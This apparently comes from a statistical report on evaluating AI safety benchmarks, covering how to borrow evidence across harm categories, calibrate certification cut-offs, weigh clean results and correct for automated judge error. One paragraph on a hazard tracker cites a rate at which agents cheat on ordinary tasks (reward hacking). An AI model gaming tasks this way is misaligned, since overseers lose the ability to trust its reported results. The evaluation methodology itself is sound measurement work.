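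OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and data change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) merged the hate and harassment tests and renamed the violence category "gore". Anthropic replaced its influence-operations test with a broader one that counts partial help as harmful. Evaluators who want to use an older model's results as evidence therefore have to rerun the current test on that model, as OpenAI did with the August version of GPT-5.

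The number of prompts is often missing as well. Neither the 2025 addendum nor the August 2026 category tables give one, although it can sometimes be inferred from the scores. The six models in the August 2026 table scored 0.943, 0.925 or 0.906 on extremism, which match 50, 49 and 48 out of 53 to three decimal places. The hate scores fit 57 prompts in the same way. If these inferred counts are right, some published categories are about as small as the 40-prompt category in the running example. GPT-5.6 Sol would then have five failures in 53 on extremism, which is compatible with a harm rate anywhere from 4% to 20%. Even a perfect 57 out of 57 on hate would fall just short of the 59 clean responses that a separate certificate requires at a 5% tolerance.

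Anthropic reports that its new influence-operations test has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. If the correlation within each scenario is 0.1, Kaur's correction for similar prompts reduces the 160 conversations to the equivalent of about 84 independent ones.

### Correlation across models

Another way to look for similarity between categories is to check whether models that do well in one also do well in others. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi et al., 2024) introduced M-ALERT, a test with 32 harm categories and about 15,000 prompts in each of five languages. It reports detailed scores for ten models that are now old.

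Scores in some categories are correlated across models. For English prompts, the scores for theft and cannabis have a rank correlation of 0.87 across the ten models. This mainly shows that some models are safer than others in general, and a single model can still be much safer in one category than in the other. GPT-4o gave safe responses to 99.4% of the theft prompts but only 90.0% of the cannabis prompts, so its harm rate was more than 16 times higher for cannabis. With a 5% tolerance, GPT-4o would pass on theft but fail on cannabis.

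Rank correlation measures how similarly two categories order the models, so it can be perfect even if every model does worse in one category than in the other. Borrowing evidence between categories for a single model requires similar harm rates. Some pairs of categories don't even correlate well, such as theft and propaganda, whose rank correlation is only 0.36.

A model's scores in other harm categories can be a misleading guide to its score in a particular one. Google's Gemma 2 gave safe responses to at least 99% of the English prompts in most categories, but to only 65% of those asking for propaganda. With few propaganda prompts, a hierarchical model would have raised the propaganda estimate towards the high scores in the other categories.

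Nine of the ten models scored below 80% on English propaganda prompts, so other models' results in the same category would have been a better guide. This fits Kawano and colleagues' finding that information specific to each group helps more than pooling alone. There are exceptions here too, such as QwQ, which often refused to write fake news but scored 92%, and Llama 3.1, which scored 55% in English but 97% in German.

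Scores also depend on the judge. Friedrich and colleagues point out that an earlier English version of the test didn't reveal the propaganda problem, because its automatic judge had no rule against propaganda. If an evaluator had used other models' scores from that version as prior evidence, the prior wouldn't have reflected the problem either.

### The case for borrowing

The best argument for borrowing evidence across categories is that they share one model and much of its safety training, so a change in training often affects many of them at once. In October 2025, 12 of the 13 scores rose with an update aimed at distress, and the score for sexual exploitation rose by 12.5 points. Astra improved on all five jailbreak categories, and half the prompts in each came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. The safety instructions in the system prompt for Anthropic's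 chat product also improved results across its categories.

These examples suggest that changes between model versions are more similar across categories than harm rates are. Among the eleven older GPT-5 categories, the log-odds of harm fell by an average of 0.45 between August and October. The standard deviation of these changes was 0.34, compared with 0.59 for the August log-odds. An evaluator who has an earlier version's results could therefore model the change in each category and borrow evidence across categories to estimate it.

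But this would have failed for the two new categories, where the log-odds fell by about 3.6, eight times the average fall in the older ones. The developer had targeted the new categories, and results in other categories couldn't show how well it had succeeded.

An update can also improve a model's results in one category and worsen them in another. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used it to regenerate the last response in a sample of past ChatGPT conversations and compared the results with GPT-5.5's. OpenAI forecast about the same number of violations on average, but it expected sexual violations to rise by about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and mental health violations to fall by about 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. It used a lenient 10% significance level and didn't correct for testing several categories, so either change could be due to chance.

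The published scores therefore give little support to treating all of a model's harm categories as exchangeable. It is more plausible that categories are exchangeable if the developer trained the model on them in similar ways and the evaluator chose and graded the prompts by similar rules. Before borrowing evidence from other categories for a new one, the evaluator should record why they added the new category and ask whether the developer has trained the model on it. If users have complained about the category and the developer hasn't yet addressed the problem, as with mental health in August 2025, the evaluator should analyse that category separately.

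## Whether a calibrated cut-off carries over

Daniells and colleagues obtained cut-offs of about 0.9 for simulated trials with particular group sizes, priors, scenarios and numbers of groups, and with a 20% response rate as the standard for an ineffective drug. If an evaluator reuses 0.9 in a safety evaluation that differs on any of these points, the cut-off may be impossible to reach, or it may let through far more than the intended 10% of unsafe categories.

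### 24 patients and 24 prompts

The existing baskets in those simulations had 24 patients each, and an effective drug had a response rate of 40%. If a statistician analyses one basket alone with a flat prior, a cut-off of 0.9 requires at least eight responders. An ineffective drug meets that requirement 9% of the time and an effective one 81% of the time, so 0.9 works well.

Now suppose an evaluator sends 24 prompts about weapons and sets the tolerance at 1%. The best possible result is no harmful responses, and with a flat prior the posterior probability that the category is safe is then

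1 − 0.99^25 = 0.22.

No result can reach 0.9, because 24 prompts often produce no harmful responses even in a category with a harm rate of several percent. To reach 0.9, the evaluator would need 229 prompts, all answered safely.

Without borrowing, a flat-prior cut-off of 0.9 still keeps false certification to about 10% for any number of prompts and any tolerance of a few percent, but its power is zero with 24 prompts.

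With the flat prior, this category can reach 0.9 only by borrowing the equivalent of 205 clean prompts from the other categories, more than eight times its own 24. The evaluator would then certify any category whose 24 answers are all safe. A category with a harm rate of exactly 1% passes that test 79% of the time, and one with a harm rate of 5% passes 29% of the time.

### Copying the prior

A different prior can cause the same problem without any borrowing. For their independent analysis, Daniells and colleagues used a normal prior on the log-odds, centred on the response rate of an ineffective drug, with a standard deviation of 10. An evaluator might copy this prior, which looks vague, and centre it on the 1% tolerance. The category would then have a 50% chance of being safe before any testing, compared with 1% under the flat prior.

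| Analysis of no harmful responses in 24 | Probability below 1% |
|---|---|
| Flat prior | 0.22 |
| Flat prior plus 205 borrowed clean prompts | 0.90 |
| Copied normal prior, no borrowing | 0.92 |

So an evaluator who copied both the prior and the 0.9 cut-off would certify the category on 24 prompts, with the same 79% error rate. With this prior, 230 clean prompts give a probability of about 0.997. The evaluator would need a cut-off near that value to keep the error rate at 10%.

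A prior that suits one domain may not suit another either. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are and how they handle harm that depends on context. So a model that reliably refuses weapons requests could still give untruthful medical advice. Because these factors describe differences between models, they don't give a value for the spread between categories within one model, but they are a reason not to assume that spread is the same in every domain.

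### Why borrowing matters less in large categories

The table gives the probability of certification for the category of 24 prompts and for a category of 2,000, each with no borrowing and with borrowing equivalent to 205 clean prompts. Both categories have a flat prior, a 1% tolerance and a cut-off of 0.9.

| True harm rate | 24 prompts, alone | 24 prompts, borrowing | 2,000 prompts, alone | 2,000 prompts, borrowing |
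|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | 89% | 86% | 95% |
| 1% | 0% | 79% | 7% | 16% |
| 2% | 0% | 62% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 0% | 29% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

With 2,000 prompts, borrowing raises the number of harmful responses allowed from 13 to 15. This still more than doubles the error rate for a category exactly at the tolerance, but it makes no practical difference for one at twice the tolerance. With 24 prompts, borrowing determines the verdict at every harm rate in the table.

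One cut-off for both categories would therefore hide a large difference in risk, so the evaluator should calibrate separately for each size.

### Different tolerances and different kinds of test

An evaluator might accept a 5% harm rate for careless financial advice but only 0.1% for help with weapons, which raises the number of clean prompts needed from 59 to 2,995. A posterior probability of 0.95 must refer to a particular tolerance, so an evaluator who calculates the probability that the harm rate is below 5% in each category hasn't tested the weapons standard.

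A harm rate can also measure different things in different domains. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, listed Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon at 5.7% for chemical misuse, 6.2% for biological misuse and 8.0% for reward hacking. The first two rates are the chance that an attack breaks the model's safeguards within one attempt. The third is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. A tolerance of 7% would accept both misuse rates and reject the cheating rate, but there is no obvious reason to tolerate successful chemical or biological misuse attacks as often as cheating on ordinary tasks. Borrowing evidence between the misuse and cheating tests would also treat an attack and an agent's run as the same kind of observation.

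Adding categories has a small effect on the sample needed per category if the evaluator analyses each one separately. If an evaluation grows from seven categories to twelve and the evaluator wants to keep the study-wide error rate below 5%, the Bonferroni correction raises the cut-off from about 0.993 to 0.996. At a tolerance of 1%, the number of clean prompts needed per category rises from 492 to 546. Extra categories can have a larger effect when the evaluator borrows evidence across them. In the simulated trials, error rates were much higher with ten baskets than with five, even after recalibration.

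### One unsafe category among safe ones

Trialists usually calibrate the cut-off for the global null, which here means a model that is unsafe in every category. Such a model is unlikely to be released, whatever its result in the newest category. A more realistic danger is a model that does well in the older categories and badly in the new one.

Suppose four older categories have 200 prompts each, the new one has 60, and the tolerance is 5%. The analysis uses a flat prior and adds a tenth of the older data to the new category's data, roughly the smallest weight the Fujikawa design allows at its looser default setting. The table gives the posterior probability that the new category is safe, with the older results held at their averages.

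| Harmful responses in 60 | Older categories at 5% | Older categories at 1.25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.71 |

If every category has a 5% harm rate (the global null), the new category passes a cut-off of 0.8 only when it has no harmful responses, which happens about 5% of the time. An evaluator who calibrated for the global null would therefore choose a cut-off of about 0.8. But if the older categories are safe, the new category can have up to three harmful responses and still pass at that cut-off, so with a 5% harm rate it passes 65% of the time.

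Raising the cut-off to 0.98 brings the error rate back to 5% in this scenario, but then only a clean result passes, as in a separate analysis. Robust calibration, which averages the error over several scenarios, would give a cut-off between the original one and 0.98, and the error rate would still be above 5% in the scenario that matters most.

### What a clean result proves

Evaluators often report that a model gave no harmful responses. Kaur calculates how often a model with a given harm rate would produce such a result by luck:

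| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The column for 520 prompts describes AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and 2,100 is the size of the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined. These sets can rule out a harm rate of 1% but not 0.01%. The figures apply to a whole test set, and a verdict on one category rests on fewer prompts. If 520 prompts covered ten categories equally, each would have 52, and a category with a harm rate of 1% would show no harmful responses 59% of the time.

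Kaur also measures how much a result should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose the harm rate is either 1% or half that. The odds of the higher rate should be multiplied by

(0.99 / 0.995)^n

after *n* prompts without a harmful response. With 520 prompts this is about 0.07, so the odds fall by a factor of 14. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the odds fall by only 23%. One harmful response in the 520 would then count for more than a clean result, raising the odds by about half.

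At the 1% rate, Kaur finds that a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence for safety as a result with a single harmful response. Both results are evidence for the lower rate, because a model with a 1% harm rate would produce about five harmful responses in 520.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Kaur sets the required multiplier at 1 / (*L* × *O*), where *L* is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay release unnecessarily, and *O* is the odds, before testing, that the model is unsafe. With *L* at 100 and even odds, an evaluator needs 915 clean prompts to choose between rates of 1% and 0.5%, and 92,097 if both rates are a hundred times lower.

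An evaluator could use results from other categories to set *O*. If the evaluator used them to put the odds at only 1 to 9, the requirement would fall from 915 prompts to 478. Readers can easily challenge this form of borrowing because they can see the odds and ask what justifies them.

A clean result also means little if the test wouldn't have found harm. Kaur recommends running the same test on a reference model known to give the harmful answers, and estimating how often it would succeed against an acceptable one. If an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it succeeds against 90% of both, a failure doesn't change the odds. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the earlier answers.

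### When prompts resemble each other

The table assumes independent prompts. Kaur's correction for families of similar prompts divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts in a family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 290 independent ones.

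Kaur warns that this is a shortcut, and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary between families. The difference matters for small categories. With 40 prompts in four families of ten, a true harm rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.1 within families, the chance of a clean result is 13% if the evaluator ignores the families, 34% with the shortcut and 24% with the beta-binomial model. The shortcut is too pessimistic here, but ignoring the families is worse.

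Sampling several responses to each prompt causes a similar problem. For Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so the share of harmful responses can't be calculated. A cut-off calibrated for one of these shares would not apply to the other.

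### Automated judges

Most large evaluations use a language model to decide which responses are harmful. Feng and colleagues allow for its mistakes with two rates: the catch rate *c*, which is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate *f*, the share of safe responses that it flags. If the true harm rate equals the tolerance, the judge should flag a share of

*f* + (*c* − *f*) × tolerance.

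Suppose people label 400 responses, 50 of them harmful. The judge catches 45 of the 50 and wrongly flags 7 of the other 350, so *c* is 90% and *f* is 2%. If the share of harmful responses were exactly at a tolerance of 5%, the judge would flag 6.4% of responses on average. The test subtracts a margin from that 6.4% to allow for chance, including the uncertainty in *c* and *f*. If the judge reviews 1,000 responses, the evaluator can certify the category if it flags at most 46.

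Feng and colleagues tried the method on two sets of toxic comments and on answers from a language model. False certification stayed near the intended 5%. With a good judge, the test had more power than one that used the human labels alone. Related methods that use the judge's labels to make the estimate from human labels more precise usually had even more power, but none did as well as a test given the judge's true error rates.

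When harm is rare, a judge must be very accurate to be useful. Under Feng and colleagues' condition, with a 5% tolerance and a true harm rate of 1%, a judge with no false alarms has to catch more than 96% of harmful responses to beat the human labels alone. A judge that catches every harmful response needs a false-alarm rate below about 1.1%. The judge in the example meets neither requirement.

Judge accuracy can also differ between categories. A judge may easily recognise a recipe for explosives but miss a reply that gently encourages a delusion, because the harm depends on the user's state of mind. Suppose the judge in the example catches only half the harmful responses in a new category and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. At a true harm rate of 5%, it would flag about 34 or 35 responses in 1,000. Under the old limit of 46, the category would pass 98% of the time, and even a category with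 an 8% harm rate would pass 35% of the time. The statistical test works as designed, but its values for *c* and *f* are wrong for the new category.

Feng and colleagues mention that judges depend on the domain, and they leave separate error rates for different types of response to future work. These rates are hard to measure in a new category because harmful examples are scarce. At a harm rate of 5%, forty responses contain two harmful ones on average, too few to estimate a catch rate. The method's error guarantee is also approximate, and Feng and colleagues warn that it may lose accuracy with very few labels or rare failures. An evaluator could collect harmful responses from a less guarded model and check how many the judge catches, though that model's harmful answers may be easier to recognise. For a category with only 40 responses, having people label them all is simpler.

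### AILuminate's fixed rule

AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, shows how a fixed rule works across categories. It grew out of a trial version that Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) described in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*. That version defined 13 hazard categories but tested only seven, using 43,090 prompts built from templates. Vidgen and colleagues told readers not to use it to assess real systems.

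Version 1.0 tests twelve hazards. They are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, sexual content and unqualified specialist advice. Ghosh and colleagues describe the grades, which apply to each hazard and to the system overall:

| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
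| Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

The reference rate comes from the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. MLCommons takes the worse of their two scores for each hazard, so only the top grade has a fixed tolerance. If the reference rate were 8% for one hazard and 0.4% for another, a system with a 3.9% violation rate in both would be graded Very Good in the first and Poor in the second. The standards will also become stricter as small open models improve.

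This arrangement handles an added hazard fairly well. MLCommons can run the reference models on the new prompts and grade the hazard without borrowing from the others. The overall grade is less stable because it pools all the responses. Suppose a system has a violation rate of 1% in seven existing hazards and 5% in five new ones, and the reference rate is 2% for every hazard. When the new hazards are added, the system hasn't changed, but its overall rate rises from 1% to 2.7% and its grade drops from Very Good to Good.

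The rule also depends on having about 1,000 prompts per hazard, because it uses the observed rate without a margin for chance. With 1,000 prompts, the top grade allows one violation, and a system with a true violation rate of 0.2% would earn that grade 41% of the time. MLCommons describes the standard elsewhere as below 0.1%, which would allow no violations and lower that chance to 14%.

With 40 prompts, the grades would become almost meaningless. If the reference rate were 2%, a system would be graded Excellent for zero violations, Good for one, Fair for two and Poor for three or more. A system with the same 2% violation rate as the reference would be graded Excellent 45% of the time, Good 36%, Fair 14% and Poor 5%.

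Ghosh and colleagues consider judge error the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, and acknowledge that a system's error band can span several grades. They designed the judge to miss as few violations as possible, which means more false alarms. In their view, comparing systems with a reference largely offsets this, because the reference is scored with the same bias. But false alarms pull the ratio of two systems' flagged rates towards 1. If the judge catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, true violation rates of 0.5% and 1% become flagged rates of 2.5% and 2.9%. A system with half the reference's violations would then be graded Good instead of Very Good. It would also have little chance of an Excellent, since even a perfectly safe system would get about 20 false alarms in 1,000 responses.

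MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that a good result doesn't mean a system is safe, only that the test found no critical weaknesses. Kaur would give a clean result more weight if the test is large enough for the harm rate in question. The two positions are compatible if a clean result counts as evidence only about prompts like those in the test. Kaur also limits the claim this way, and finds that two common sets of harmful prompts differ measurably from ordinary user queries.

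### Recalibrating for an added category

An evaluator who adds a category can use the following procedure, which combines the safeguards above:

1. **Fix the rule before seeing any results.** Record why the category is being added, the prompts, the scoring rule, the tolerance, the highest acceptable false certification rate and the categories from which it may borrow. Kaur recommends registering such decisions publicly before any decision about release.
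2. **Check the measurements.** Estimate the judge's error rates in the new category, or have people label the responses. Count the families of similar prompts, and run the test on a model known to give harmful answers.
3. **Simulate mixed scenarios.** Set the new category's harm rate at the tolerance, and let the number of safe older categories run from none to all. Use the planned numbers of prompts, and include similar prompts and judge errors.
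4. **Set the cut-off for the worst scenario.** If no cut-off keeps false certification below the ceiling and still lets the category pass, the evaluator needs more prompts.
5. **Report the result with and without borrowing.** Give the number of prompts and harmful responses, both posterior probabilities and the worst-case error rate.

The third step is easier if the older results are complete. A category with 40 prompts can have only 41 results, from 0 to 40 harmful responses. The evaluator can work out which results would lead to a certificate, then calculate how often an unsafe category would produce those results.

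The fifth category from the start of the report has 40 prompts, no harmful responses, a 5% tolerance and a cut-off of 0.95. The four older categories each have two harmful responses in 200. Suppose the evaluator decided beforehand that the new category could borrow the equivalent of at most 40 prompts.

| | Without borrowing | With borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the harm rate is below 5% | 0.88 | 0.97 |
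| Verdict at a cut-off of 0.95 | Not certified | Certified |
| Worst-case false certification, independent prompts | 0% | 13% |
| Worst-case false certification, four families of ten | 0% | 24% |

The 13% is the worst case for any set of older results. Even if every older response had been safe, a single harmful response in the new category would lower the probability to 0.92, and the category would fail. The 24% assumes a correlation of 0.1 within each family.

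An evaluator with a 5% ceiling should therefore withhold the certificate despite the posterior probability of 0.97, and write more prompts, preferably in new families.
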